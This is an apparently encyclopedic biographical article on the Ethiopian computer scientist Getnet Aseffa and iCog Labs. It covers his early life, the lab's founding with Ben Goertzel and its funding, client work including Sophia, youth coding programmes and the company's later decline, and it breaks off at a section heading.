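# Getnet Aseffa: Ethiopian engineer and founder of iCog Labs

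## Who is Getnet Aseffa, and what led Getnet to artificial intelligence?

Getnet Aseffa is an Ethiopian computer scientist who founded iCog Labs, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Addis Ababa, with the American researcher Ben Goertzel. They hoped the company would help build machines with the full range of human intelligence. iCog Labs says it was founded in 2013 and now has more than 200 experts in Addis Ababa and Dubai. It was the first AI lab in Ethiopia, according to Undark's *In Artificial Intelligence, Young Ethiopians Eye a Fertile Future*, and its programmers wrote part of the software for Sophia, a talking humanoid robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. In 2008, five years before the company was founded, about 360,000 people in Ethiopia, or 0.4% of the population, had internet access.

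Ethiopians go by their first name, and the second is normally the father's name rather than a family name. "Getnet" is therefore the right short form, although several foreign journalists write "Aseffa" or "Assefa" on second mention. The podcast page Habesha in Tech's *My Tech Journey with Getnet Aseffa [P2]* gives his name in Amharic script as ጌትነት አሰፋ. Sources in English spell his second name in at least three ways. Goertzel writes Aseffa, Undark and Africanews' *Ethiopia aims to become Africa's artificial intelligence (AI) giant* (2018) use Assefa, and a company post listed on iCog Labs' *Articles page 5* has Asefa. Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Catches Fire in Ethiopia* uses a longer form of the same man's name, Getnet Aseffa Gezaw.

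### Workshop, army, college

Nearly everything published about Getnet's youth goes back to one profile, *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt* (Lewton, 2020), for which the journalist Thomas Lewton interviewed him over Skype during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Getnet Aseffa, the Ethiopian transhumanist betting on AI for development* (Koba, 2022) mostly repeats that profile. The story is therefore Getnet's own, told in his thirties, and neither writer quotes a relative, teacher or classmate who might confirm it.

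By this account, he grew up in a deprived part of Addis Ababa, in a family with little access to electricity, clean water or health care. Two of his sisters died because they could not get basic medicines. He told Lewton that many people accepted such conditions as natural, but he came to see technology as a way out. He had earlier told Undark that as a boy he played with household appliances and wondered why people farmed by hand when they could use machines.

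As a teenager he repaired cars, radios and computers in a mechanical and electrical workshop, and he wrote basic software for small businesses. He enjoyed tinkering, but said "mostly what drove me was survival". His earnings helped the family buy school uniforms and books. He also started holding seminars in the local community hall, where he and his peers discussed how to change their circumstances and designed technical solutions to their own needs. He says he knew nothing about AI at the time.

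Lewton places the workshop years in the late 1990s, which is probably a little early. In a November 2015 article for the French newspaper Le Monde, translated into English by Karas-Delcourt, Emeline Wuilbercq gave Getnet's age as 28. Undark gave it as 31 in 2018, and Lewton as 34 in 2020. The first two ages imply a birth in 1986 or 1987, and the third implies 1985 or 1986. All three are correct only if Getnet was born in the last weeks of 1986 and Lewton's profile dates from the very end of 2020, so it is more likely that one of the ages is off by a year. Getnet turned thirteen around 1999 or 2000, and most of his teenage work came after that.

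According to Lewton, Getnet learned much of what he knew from YouTube videos and do-it-yourself websites before he reached college. But YouTube opened only in 2005, when he was about 18, and few Ethiopians could have watched it. Goertzel (2012), in *Four Days at the Frontiers of Ethiopian Futurism*, found that most Ethiopians with internet access still had connections too slow for online video. The videos could not have helped Getnet before the very end of his teens, and quite possibly they helped him most once he had a better connection.

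He got that connection by joining the army. Most public universities in Ethiopia had no computers, according to Lewton, but the Defence Engineering College did, and Getnet did two years of military service to get a place there. He called his time at the college "the beginning of everything". He had round-the-clock internet access, second-hand computers, and plenty of electronics and robotics, and he could open up aeroplanes and helicopters to see how they worked.

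The civilian route might not have taught him AI anyway. When Goertzel toured university laboratories in Addis Ababa in 2012, he saw modest but working equipment for robotics and optics. The computer engineering department listed courses in AI and machine learning, but nobody on the staff had the expertise to teach them, so anyone in the city who wanted to learn the subject had to learn much of it alone.

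The year Getnet graduated is uncertain. In Karas-Delcourt's translation, he graduated in computer science in 2012 and then co-created iCog Labs. In the French original, whose opening iCog Labs reprinted, 2012 is the year the lab was created, and Getnet was then "fraîchement diplômé" (newly graduated), so he could have finished in 2011. The podcast Habesha in Tech introduces him as a computer science and engineering graduate of "Ethiopian Defense University", presumably the same institution under another name. None of these sources dates his military service. If his course took four or five years, he served sometime between 2004 and 2008, when he was about 20.

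According to Habesha in Tech's description of its January 2023 interview, Getnet began his career as a software engineer at "a variety of companies" before starting his own. The description contains no company names or dates, the episode's page has no transcript, and the press profiles do not name an employer either. He finished his degree in about 2012 and had a company by 2013, which leaves little time for such jobs in between. He may have held them while he was studying, or the phrase may refer to the programs he wrote for small businesses as a teenager.

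*A Harvard Financier, Jeffrey Epstein, Advances Artificial Intelligence in Ethiopia* describes Getnet as a programmer at Addis Ababa University and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It deserves little trust, as it is an unsigned publicity draft about Epstein, a financier and sex offender, which the website Epstein Exposed reproduces from US Justice Department files. The draft has an "X" in place of Getnet's age and spells his last name three different ways. It also calls Goertzel the "Chief Financial Advisor" of iCog Labs, whereas the company's *About Us* page lists him as chief scientific advisor. Goertzel was once the institute's director of research, as the draft correctly notes, so the claim that Getnet worked there may come from confusing the two men. Nothing in Goertzel's 2012 articles about Getnet suggests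 that he had a job in California.

### The Singularity

At the college Getnet began to read about AI and other new technologies, and a friend told him about an article in Time magazine, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman wrote the article, as the Foresight Institute noted in *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology*, though Lewton and Koba both credit it to its subject, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. It was the cover story of the issue dated February 21, 2011, which is the firmest date in Getnet's early life. He was then about 24 and near the end of his degree.

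The article's theme was the Singularity, Kurzweil's name for a time when humans merge with far more capable machine intelligence. The word comes from astrophysics, where it refers to a point, such as the inside of a black hole, at which the ordinary rules of physics do not apply, as The Next Web explained in *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011). Grossman wrote in Time that readers would have to suppress an "intellectual gag reflex", and he asked them to treat the Singularity as a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth.

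After the article, Getnet read Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, three times in one week. The book is based on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that technology advances exponentially. It multiplies by some factor in each period, while people intuitively expect it to grow by a fixed amount. Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about a billion, and half of the total arrives in the last doubling, so a process can look unimpressive for decades and then quickly surpass everything around it.

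Kurzweil's view is that researchers would have to work out how the brain functions before engineers could build machines that surpass people. This may take billions of molecule-sized robots to map the brain's neurons. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he chose 2045 as the date for "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He predicted that the non-biological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

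Philosophy Now's review *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that the brain does not work by algorithm. If Penrose is right, a complete map of the neurons might not show how the brain works, and exponential growth in computing would not either. Kurzweil concedes that nobody has yet explained consciousness in physical terms. Looking back on the book, Getnet told Lewton that it had "created a roadmap from the past to the future", and he dwelt on its scope and the power of Kurzweil's speculation.

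The book also belongs to a wider movement, transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond their present biological limits. Lewton describes Getnet as a transhumanist. The book depends on a kind of machine that did not exist in 2011, which researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI able to learn and reason across the whole range of tasks that people can do. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles one kind of task, so a program that predicts which power transformers will fail cannot also teach a child to read. Some writers use "strong AI" to mean much the same thing as AGI, though Philosophy Now's reviewer reserves the term for machines that exceed the human brain.

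### Seminars and a correspondence

Also in 2011, Getnet wrote to Amara Angelica, the editor of KurzweilAI, a website devoted to Kurzweil's ideas and related technology. According to Goertzel, the two corresponded regularly. Angelica sent links to material on the Singularity and related subjects, which Getnet used to prepare public seminars in Addis Ababa. These were on a larger scale than the seminars he had run in the community hall as a teenager. He held them every one to three months, covering AGI, the Singularity, self-driving cars and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). A photograph in KurzweilAI's *AI and Ethiopia* (2012), also by Goertzel, shows Getnet at one of the seminars, explaining Kurzweil's idea of exponential growth in computing.

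Goertzel put the audience at around 700 people each time. That figure probably came from Getnet or his friends, since Goertzel does not describe attending one of these large events, and when he came to speak in person Getnet deliberately kept the room to between 50 and 70 people to encourage discussion. Three years later Le Monde reported several hundred students, teachers and curious members of the public at each seminar, in Karas-Delcourt's translation. This is vaguer but compatible, so a regular audience in the hundreds seems safe to accept. If the series began soon after the letters to Angelica, as Goertzel's order of events suggests, Getnet was attracting large audiences while he was still a student at a military college, or had only just left it.

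Getnet also met a collaborator through this correspondence: Goertzel, who led OpenCog, an open-source project that aims to build AGI. Angelica knew that Goertzel liked far-off places and introduced the two men by email. Goertzel dates the introduction to February 2012 at the start of his KurzweilAI article, but later in the article he writes of connecting with Getnet "last year". This is most likely a slip, since Getnet first wrote to Angelica in 2011.

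In the company's later account, *A Look Back at the First AGI Seminar in Ethiopia*, Tsegaye writes that Getnet and Goertzel met by accident during a Skype session with Angelica. Goertzel's account is more reliable because he was one of the two men and wrote within months of the event. Tsegaye was writing about two years afterward and may have been thinking of a real Skype call that took place soon after the first emails. Getnet arranged for Goertzel to use that call to lecture to an audience at the Addis Ababa Institute of Technology, part of the city's main university. Goertzel spoke about the Singularity and AGI, and the audience's questions ranged from near-term practical uses of AI to the dangers of an AGI more capable than people.

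By then Getnet wanted more than lectures, so he invited Goertzel to Ethiopia to help plan the country's first AI research laboratory. Goertzel flew to Addis Ababa in September 2012.

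## How was iCog Labs founded, and who paid for it?

Goertzel, an American born in Brazil, split 2012 between Hong Kong and Washington, and Addis Ababa was a convenient stop about midway between them. He had been pursuing AGI since the 1980s, usually short of money. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, a statement he posted in early 2026, he recalled that hardly anyone believed in AGI for most of his career and that he had approached hundreds of possible funders.

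OpenCog, the AGI project Goertzel co-founded, has programmers on several continents, and anyone may use or change its software. According to iCog Labs' *About iCog*, its best parts are the Atomspace and MOSES. The Atomspace stores the system's knowledge. Each item carries a level of confidence and a share of the system's attention, so the system can combine pieces of knowledge without treating them all as equally certain or relevant. MOSES, short for Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search, writes small programs by a process modelled on natural selection. It produces many candidates, tests how well each fits the data, keeps the best, alters them and tests again. Given past readings from a few thousand power transformers, for example, it would search for a short program that picks out the ones that later failed. Such a search is narrow AI on its own, but Goertzel bet that parts like these,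 sharing one store of knowledge, would eventually add up to general intelligence.

### Four days in September

Getnet filled the visit with meetings and took Goertzel to hear music every night. One night Getnet climbed on stage and asked the band to dedicate a song to the visiting AI professor.

They met a Turkish doctoral student who made a living repairing drones in poor countries. She told Goertzel that a lot of Ethiopian data existed only in handwritten Amharic, which no available software could read. He later learned at the Addis Ababa Institute of Technology that students there had written many master's theses on this problem, but nobody had thoroughly tested their code or turned it into a product. Goertzel kept meeting clever people who worked on related projects but barely knew of one another. In his article for KurzweilAI, he concluded that Ethiopia already had the expertise for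 nearly all the AI projects he could think of and that the government had the money, but he thought the country lacked an organisation to carry them out.

Goertzel's seminar on the Tuesday lasted two and a half hours. The small audience was mostly lecturers, graduate students and university administrators, with a few senior government officials. He covered the Singularity, AGI, machine learning and its use against disease and ageing, and finally what AI could do for Ethiopia, which interested people most. That last part drew on ideas he and Getnet had discussed over the previous two days, such as predicting faults in the power grid and flying small drones over fields to track crop disease. A smartphone tutor might teach children in villages with no high school. A phone with a microscope attachment could photograph a blood sample and send the picture to a doctor or an AI system elsewhere.

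The audience was less enthusiastic about human-level AI and abolishing ageing. Goertzel attributed this to religion. He thought many Ethiopians felt that such changes went against a natural order given by God, although some people in science and technology were more flexible and as keen as any Western futurist. He formed this impression on a visit of a few days, and the audience may have had other reasons, including doubt that anyone could build such a machine. Even the sceptics were happy with AI that would help cure diseases or run factories and farms better. A laboratory in Addis Ababa could therefore expect much more local interest in its applications than in the goal that had brought Getnet and Goertzel together.

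On the last day they met the institute's director, a Korean who had left Samsung two months earlier, and discussed opening an AI laboratory inside the institute. The administrators liked the idea and hoped that foreign professors, teaching by video link, might make up for the lack of AI lecturers. Getnet and Goertzel eventually set up a private company, and they worked with the institute on a master's degree in AI instead, which went slowly too. When Goertzel returned in January 2014, the company had planned a large public seminar at the institute. Tsegaye wrote that the institute was not ready and asked instead for a small meeting with officials, at which it promised to launch the degree.

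### Cheap programmers and foreign clients

Goertzel was amazed by how little programmers earned. Those who knew C++, Java and the theory of algorithms generally made about $100 a month, and experienced experts perhaps $200. A decent internet connection cost hundreds of dollars a month, so it could easily cost more than the programmer who used it. A friend of Getnet's who built robots complained that shipping a $5 part from abroad could cost $100. In KurzweilAI, Goertzel argued that these conditions favoured AI, which needs only computers, an internet connection and good programmers, over robotics, nanotechnology and biotechnology, which need expensive laboratories.

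The fullest account of how this became a company is an email Goertzel wrote on 15 August 2014, on a flight to Addis Ababa. He wrote it as material for a promotional article, so he had reason to make the story attractive, but he was also one of the two people who made the plan. The plan was for Goertzel to introduce Getnet to Western software entrepreneurs, who would send work to Addis Ababa because it cost much less there than in India, China or Eastern Europe. The clients' fees would cover the programmers' wages, and the company would spend the surplus on research for OpenCog, which had no customers of its own. The founders also hoped the paid work would sometimes produce ideas for the research, and they wanted to write software for African languages, which few people had attempted.

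Low wages were part of the attraction for Goertzel. He believed his design could lead to human-level AI but might take hundreds more person-years of programming. At $200 a month, 300 person-years would cost $720,000 in wages, compared with $30 million at a salary of $100,000 a year. No university or donor was offering him that much, and he did not want to leave AGI to the large technology companies. He hoped OpenCog would become the "Linux of AGI", after the free operating system that volunteers and companies around the world build together.

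The plan had weaknesses. A programmer who learns AI becomes worth more to other employers, so successful training would tend to push up the low wages that made the company cheap. Client projects also took time away from OpenCog. In the email, Goertzel worried about a more immediate problem, which was that clients would pay for AI work but nobody Getnet had introduced him to knew enough AI to do it. He did not discuss the other two.

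They also had little experience with GitHub, a website where programmers share and combine code, or with agile development, in which a team builds software in short cycles and revises its plans as it goes. Getnet could have avoided this problem by opening an ordinary outsourcing firm, but according to Goertzel, that did not suit him because his aim was "to bring the Singularity to Ethiopia". So the company needed money to pay people while they learned.

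Each of the first programmers worked with a partner from the OpenCog team, usually someone in Hong Kong, and took online university-style courses on Coursera. Later recruits had it easier because the first group could teach them. In January 2014, two OpenCog developers from Hong Kong and a colleague from Seattle came to Addis Ababa with Goertzel. Tsegaye, who was not a programmer, watched them start work with the local team at once and explain how to write programs that process human language. Soon afterwards, two of the early programmers moved to Hong Kong to join the OpenCog team at the Polytechnic University there.

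Goertzel wrote that clever graduates were easy to find, and that the company could have grown much faster if it had been willing to train people less well. But Getnet had told the Addis Ababa magazine Zoma that a lack of skilled labour was one of the biggest problems in the field (Tseagye, *Artificial Intelligence In Addis*, 2013). The two remarks are compatible because Ethiopia had plenty of computer science graduates but almost none who had studied AI.

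### The date and the first name

Most sources, including Undark and iCog Labs itself, date the company to 2013. The main source for 2012 is the article in Worth, which Techonomy first published in August 2015. Le Monde gave the same year three months later. An early draft of the Techonomy article, *Artificial Intelligence Ignites in Ethiopia*, also has 2012, but it is not independent evidence. The draft shares several details with Goertzel's email of August 2014, such as a planned second office in Hawassa. The email contains no founding year, so the writer may have worked out the year from the date of Goertzel's first visit.

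Goertzel's writings from the time point to a founding date of 2013. In late October 2012 he still described the laboratory as one Getnet had asked him to help plan. He suggested that Addis Ababa University might one day create an organisation for such work, and said only that he would keep talking to his Ethiopian colleagues. He had not yet found an investor, and had no other way to pay for the training. Getnet could conceivably have registered a company in the last weeks of 2012, but a working laboratory with programmers almost certainly dates from 2013. The two men had the idea in 2012, which is probably how the earlier date arose.

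The company was first called Addis AI Lab. Hruy Tsegaye used that name in a November 2013 article in Zoma, and the company's editors later added a note to their copy explaining that it dated from the early days. Tsegaye had joined the team by the time he reported on Goertzel's return visit in January 2014. That account uses the name iCog Labs, so the change probably came around the turn of the year. It had certainly happened by 27 July 2014, when Goertzel corrected a correspondent who still used the old name. The "Cog" presumably comes from OpenCog.

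### The money

iCog Labs started with $50,000 and four programmers, according to Undark, whose reporters interviewed Getnet five years later. They did not say who provided the money. Goertzel named the seed investor as Sander Olson, a friend in the Washington area who wrote for the futurist blog Next Big Future and put money into young technology companies. Goertzel had told him about Getnet and his circle of programmers during a visit to Washington. Olson saw value in low-cost AI outsourcing, and liked the thought of being first to bring AI software development to a country of 90 million people. Goertzel spells his name both Olson and Olsen in the same email, and iCog Labs lists him as Sander Olsen, strategic advisor.

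Goertzel gave no figure for the investment. Olson's money may have been all or most of the $50,000, but neither source connects the two. Four programmers on $200 a month each cost $9,600 a year, so $50,000 would have covered their wages for about five years, or a good deal less after paying for an office, computers and a usable internet connection.

The company needed a cushion like this because the outsourcing was slow to begin. Tseagye reported that in November 2013 it had five research projects and only one small commercial one. He also wrote that OpenCog had outsourced research to the lab, so OpenCog may have paid for some of it, but Goertzel said that commercial work paid for OpenCog. By August 2014, according to Goertzel, iCog Labs supported itself from consulting. If he was right, the plan had begun to work within about a year and a half.

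Jeffrey Epstein's publicity claimed that he had helped launch AI in Ethiopia, but he gave nothing until the company was already running. In the email of August 2014, Goertzel was replying to someone at Epstein's foundation who wanted to publish an article about the lab. He explained that the foundation had not funded iCog Labs and that its donations had gone to OpenCog's work in Hong Kong. (The US Justice Department released the email as document EFTA00693914, and Epstein Exposed carries a machine-read copy.) He added that he would welcome support for the Ethiopian lab and did not mind a press release that linked it with the foundation. Publicity had also come before money in 2013, when Goertzel told Epstein, in an email headed *Publicity, funding, book published, AGI, etc*, that people kept congratulating Goertzel on a windfall he had not received. But in his 2026 statement, Goertzel listed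 a donation of $25,000 to the AI lab in Ethiopia in 2014, and said it interested Epstein largely as material for a press release. Both accounts can be right if the gift came after 15 August. Goertzel compiled the list mostly from the released emails and warned that details might be slightly off, but Scientific American's *Epstein files show a complicated relationship with science and journalism* (2026) also refers to a lab in Ethiopia that Epstein had helped to fund. Goertzel wrote that he deeply regretted dealing with Epstein, and Mycroft, in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million* (2026), reported no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes. Getnet neither sent nor received these emails, and they show no dealings between him and Epstein.

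## What has iCog Labs done, and what is Getnet's role now?

Consulting fees supported iCog Labs from 2014, and some of its most important work came through Goertzel. As chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, he led the software team behind Sophia, according to TWIML's *Ben Goertzel*. He also heads SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI programs are supposed to sell their services to people and to one another. In a company profile from about 2018, iCog Labs wrote that it led the building of this marketplace, working with engineers in Russia, Hong Kong and other countries. Getnet made a smaller claim that September, telling Africanews that the lab was "a core participant". An unknown company in Addis Ababa would have struggled to win such contracts without Goertzel, but relying on him also made the lab dependent on how well his ventures did.

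### Other clients

The 2018 profile has the fullest list of iCog Labs' other customers. In January 2017, the lab began work on a chatbot for BuildDirect, a Vancouver company that sells heavy home-improvement products online. The chatbot was meant to answer customers by phone or text and to learn from records of earlier conversations between customers and staff. The lab worked on software that recommends songs for Polo Grounds Music. Undark also names Huawei as a client.

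For Hershey, the American chocolate maker, the lab wrote a program to predict trends from past data. iCog Labs conceded that the predictions were sometimes wrong, but argued that even a guess more likely to be wrong than right was too important to ignore. Such a guess can be worth considering when the program picks one outcome from many, but on a yes-or-no question it would be less accurate than a coin toss. The profile is marketing copy and careless in places (it wrongly describes Hershey as buying Nestlé), so it is better evidence of whom the company worked for than of how well the software performed.

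The genetics work relied on MOSES, OpenCog's software for evolving programs. For example, MOSES could search genetic data from long-lived people and from others for a short program that distinguishes the two groups. The genes that appear in the best programs become candidates for closer study. Stevia First, a biotechnology company, hired the lab to look for genes connected with diabetes and long life. A Hong Kong client paid for MOZI, a tool that would let biologists upload genetic data and run such analyses without being AI specialists.

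The programmers worked with an unreliable power supply. In the early days, a power cut could destroy hundreds of lines of code, Getnet said in Karas-Delcourt's translation of the 2015 Le Monde article. By 2015, they backed up their work almost every minute, and the company kept its servers in Germany.

### How much of Sophia came from Addis Ababa?

Accounts of the lab's part in Sophia vary. Undark wrote that programmers in Addis Ababa "partly developed" the software, and Associated Press' *Ethiopia's new prime minister meets with humanoid robot* has much the same wording. Mail & Guardian's *Ethiopia’s Prime Minister got stood up — by a robot* (2018) credits the lab with "some of her code". Getnet claimed more in China Daily's *Humanoid Sophia makes real impact on young Ethiopian AI enthusiasts* (2018), where he said his company had worked with Hanson Robotics for four years and had built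 Sophia's emotional expressions and "an engine called cognitive engine". Four years later Koba repeated this as fact, without attributing it to him.

The company's own list of tasks, given in the 2018 profile, supports the smaller claims. Its programmers worked on software for Hanson's robots that tracks objects and eyes, identifies who is speaking, guesses a speaker's gender from the voice, and recognises objects and situations. These are all perception tasks. Getnet's example of the cognitive engine was that Sophia would look at a crowd and recognise a meeting or an expo. That sounds like the situation recognition on the list, though "cognitive engine" is a grander term for it. He was probably describing real work, but it was only one part of what a robot needs to hold a conversation. The profile does not list facial expressions among the lab's tasks, so that claim depends on Getnet's word.

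Still, iCog Labs was more than an occasional contractor. Hanson Robotics published most of its code but kept some private, and according to the profile, only authorised programmers in Hong Kong and at iCog Labs could open the private code. The evidence is consistent with the lab having written a substantial share of the perception software, in a team led by the lab's own co-founder. This work did not amount to building human-like intelligence, because Sophia had none. Experts told The Verge (2017) that the robot was more illusion than intelligence.

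Sophia's visit to Ethiopia made the connection widely known. The robot reached Addis Ababa on Friday 29 June 2018, but a bag of its parts had gone missing at Frankfurt airport. The organisers cancelled a press conference at the National Museum, and Sophia missed a dinner with the new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed. Getnet assured reporters that his team could find replacement parts, according to Africanews' *Sophia the robot misses dinner with Ethiopia PM after losing some parts* (2018). Abiy met the robot the following Monday. His chief of staff wrote afterwards that the prime minister was pleased to hear of iCog Labs' part in its development, according to Africanews' *Sophia the robot meets Ethiopia PM attends ICT expo* (2018).

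Sophia spoke to Abiy in Amharic, its first language after English. This was probably the lab's most distinctive contribution to the visit, and it came late. In Undark's article that May, Eman Asfaw, a software engineering student training young people in one of the lab's programmes, still described Amharic language processing for Sophia as something she could only imagine. The lab probably prepared a limited amount of Amharic for the occasion. According to Lewton's profile in Almost Emerging, Sophia told Abiy that his friends had taught it "a little Amharic".

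On the Tuesday, Sophia appeared at a technology expo. China Daily reported a crowd of more than 200,000 young enthusiasts, but that figure deserves little trust because the same article said Sophia had more than 2 billion followers, over a quarter of humanity. Getnet's later recollection of "thousands and thousands" of children, some from rural districts, is easier to believe.

### YaNetu, the tutor

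The lab's most ambitious in-house project was YaNetu, a virtual teacher for places with too few teachers. By November 2015, ten programmers had spent a year on an Android app in which an animated Ethiopian woman, Mrs Yanetu, taught reading, writing and basic mathematics. iCog Labs paid for this itself, out of a turnover of almost €140,000 a year. If the ten earned the $200 a month that Goertzel had quoted for experienced programmers in 2012, they cost $24,000 a year, about a sixth of that turnover.

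The simple lessons were the first stage of YaNetu. Later versions were supposed to recognise a pupil's emotions, answer questions in Amharic, and adapt their teaching to each child's interests, abilities and way of learning. For instance, a child who liked football but struggled with subtraction might get sums about goals. Undark reported that the tutor used the same software as Sophia, so iCog could reuse its work for Hanson Robotics. Getnet wanted to give away tablets with the app in rural Ethiopia and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, and he expected a tablet eventually to cost no more than a book.

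Some of this worked. Undark published a photograph of schoolchildren learning to count with YaNetu, and the 2018 profile lists it among the company's current projects. Neither Lewton in 2020 nor Koba in 2022 mentions it, and iCog Labs' present home page doesn't include it among the company's research and products. YaNetu almost certainly never became a product of the company. In January 2026 Hiruy Tsegaye, a product manager at iCog Labs and presumably the Tsegaye who chronicled its early years, told Addis Fortune that "we don't have our own product".

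None of these sources explains why the work stopped. Lack of money is a likely reason, since the free tablets required far more than the company earned. Working in Amharic was also difficult, because a program has to learn from many recordings to understand children's speech, and few existed. Others have since made progress with the language. Addis Fortune reported that Addis AI, a younger company unconnected with iCog Labs' original name, has an Amharic assistant with 10,000 daily users.

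### Football, competitions and coding classes

According to Lewton, iCog Labs spent its profits on education and support for young inventors. In 2015 Getnet showed Le Monde's reporter a Chinese-made robot that found and kicked a blue plastic ball, using a processor developed by an Ethiopian student. He promised a national robot football competition within months. Under the rules in the 2018 profile, universities would field teams of three humanoid robots with no remote control. The robots would all be of the same kind, so a team could win only through better electronics and software.

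The company would first hold a seminar at each university. The university would then buy the equipment, and its students would have three months to prepare. iCog Labs claimed agreements with more than 21 Ethiopian universities, and Koba later put the company's university partnerships at 36. But robots were expensive to import. Tsegay reported in *AIs, Ethiopian Food and iCog Labs* that Lin Kayser, a former engineering director at Adobe who visited with Goertzel in February 2015, raised the high import tax with Ethiopia's deputy science minister. The profile describes the tournament as an annual event that had already launched, but it gives no match results.

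Solve IT was a competition for inventions of any kind. It ran nationally for ten months, in Addis Ababa and 14 other cities, and was open to people aged 18 to 28, according to a description of iCog Labs on a civic organisations' website. Entrants needed no experience. They learned some coding, electronics and business, then tried to solve a problem in their own community. Undark's reporters watched students in Mekelle test a model of a self-driving tractor, which stopped and started awkwardly and was far from something a farmer could use.

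Getnet's favourite example was more modest. A young man in Gambela, a poor region in the west, came from a farming family that produced two litres of milk a day because nobody would buy more. He won a smartphone in a competition, taught himself programming from downloaded videos, and wrote an app that recorded the number and location of cows in nearby villages. A driver with a three-wheeled scooter used the app to find the shortest route for collecting surplus milk, and dropped off feed on the way. Getnet called it the "Uber of milk". He told Lewton the story without naming the man or the app, so it is hard to check, but the technology it describes is ordinary.

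Anyone Can Code was for younger pupils. By about 2018 it had given free workshops, training and weekly programming tips to more than 1,500 high-school students. It also had an academy for children aged 6 to 10, which taught Scratch, a language for building programs from coloured blocks, to about a dozen children in its first three months. Two years later Lewton wrote that the programme had reached over 20,000 young people through after-school clubs and summer camps. *AI in Ethiopia*, a study for the mobile industry's association, GSMA, put the total at more than 36,000 in 17 cities by April 2025 (Humeau, 2025).

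These totals probably include people who had only brief contact with the programme as well as those it trained. Lewton's 20,000 had learned to program "and access the internet", and Humeau's 36,000 are people the programme "reached". The totals show that the programme became large, but not how many participants can now write a program.

The programme has since become a separate company, now called iCog, led by Betelhem Dessie, who was a Solve IT coordinator in 2018. According to MWC Barcelona's *Betelhem Dessie*, iCog also runs a coding course for girls in public high schools and DigiTruck, a mobile classroom with its own power supply that travels to remote areas.

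### Leyu

The affiliate's main AI project, Leyu (from the Amharic word for "identify" or "label"), aims to fix the shortage of language data. Ethiopians speak more than 80 languages, and only Amharic has much digital content. Leyu, which iCog started in 2024, pays native speakers to supply text and recordings through a mobile or web app. A contributor might read a displayed sentence aloud. Language experts then check and sort the recordings. Both groups earn double the minimum wage. Researchers are to get the data free, while companies will pay to use it commercially.

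iCog released the first voice data in February 2025, covering letters and words in Amharic, Tigrinya, Somali and Afaan Oromo. It wants 50,000 hours of speech in these languages before it moves on to specialised vocabulary for farming and health care. A thousand people would each have to record 50 hours to reach that, so letters and words are a very early step. The project lives mainly on grants, and much of its money goes on the processors needed to train language models. Humeau's account is detailed but not independent, because iCog did some of the preliminary research for the study.

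### From 154 employees to 55

Figures for iCog Labs' size are hard to compare because some include employees and others include anyone who works for it. The 2018 profile lists 21 full-time programmers and engineers and more than 30 part-time juniors. Undark wrote the same year that the team had grown 20-fold in five years, which would mean about 80 people if it started with the original four. Lewton reported over 100 programmers in 2020.

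According to an Addis Fortune article published on 10 January 2026, the number of employees then fell from 154 before the COVID-19 pandemic to 55, and the number of freelancers halved. (The date 27 June 2020 also appears above the text, but it must be wrong because the article discusses events of 2025.) The company had four active projects left, including a system for checking claims and rating their sources, and software that finds idle computing power on people's phones and laptops so the owners can rent it out.

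The pandemic was probably only part of the cause. It made remote work normal, and Ethiopian specialists could then sign contracts directly with foreign firms. Hiruy put freelance rates at $25 an hour, or about $4,000 for a full month, compared with the $100 to $200 a month that Goertzel found in 2012. Humeau reports that trained people also leave the affiliate for better-paid remote jobs. iCog Labs had built its business on the gap between Ethiopian and foreign wages, and its best programmers no longer needed the company to profit from that gap. iCog Labs is now looking for customers in Ethiopia.

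The company's home page lists "200+" experts, which is hard to reconcile with 55 employees. The larger number may include freelancers and the affiliate, where Betelhem leads a team of 60, or it may be out of date.

### Who runs the company now?

Getnet was chief executive by February 2015, when Tsegay described him welcoming Goertzel's party at the airport. Undark and China Daily gave him the same title in 2018, as does an undated leadership list on iCog Labs' older website. That text is probably from before 2018, since it does not include SingularityNET among the company's partners. The latest dated source is Habesha in Tech, which introduced him as founder and chief executive on 20 January 2023.

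Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show whether Getnet still runs iCog Labs. The company's current home page names the two founders but no chief executive, and Addis Fortune's January 2026 article quotes Hiruy but does not mention Getnet. None of these sources reports that he has left or been replaced. He may well still run the company, but the last firm evidence that he did is almost four years old.

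Betelhem is not Getnet's successor, though their companies' similar names can suggest it. Her MWC Barcelona biography, which must date from 2024 or later because it mentions Leyu, describes her as founder and chief executive of iCog and chief advisor at iCog Labs. The 2024 agenda of the beneficial AGI conference BGI-24 lists her as co-founder and chief executive of iCog Anyone Can Code, the affiliate's former name. She was 25 when the biography appeared, so she was in her early teens when Getnet and Goertzel founded iCog Labs.

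## What does Getnet expect from advanced AI, and what does Getnet want Ethiopia to do?

Getnet gave most of his published views on advanced AI in interviews between 2013 and 2020. He argued that people should merge with intelligent machines, that AI tools should be open to everyone, and that Ethiopia should move to AI without first industrialising as richer countries did.

He may have changed his mind since. His latest long interview, Habesha in Tech's *My Tech Journey with Getnet Aseffa*, came out in January 2023. Its description covers raising money, mentoring and technology for social good, but doesn't mention AGI or merging. That May, iCog Labs' *10 Years in the Future* gave the company's mission as "to transcend and enhance humankind" with AI. This sounds like Getnet, but the company's publicity staff wrote it and did not quote him. Even his LinkedIn description of himself, which Koba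 quoted in 2022, is partly company language. Its wording about a hoped-for breakthrough in the ability of AI "to think, learn and create" also appears in a company profile from about 2018 on the job site Ethiojobs, though he may well have written both.

### Merging with machines

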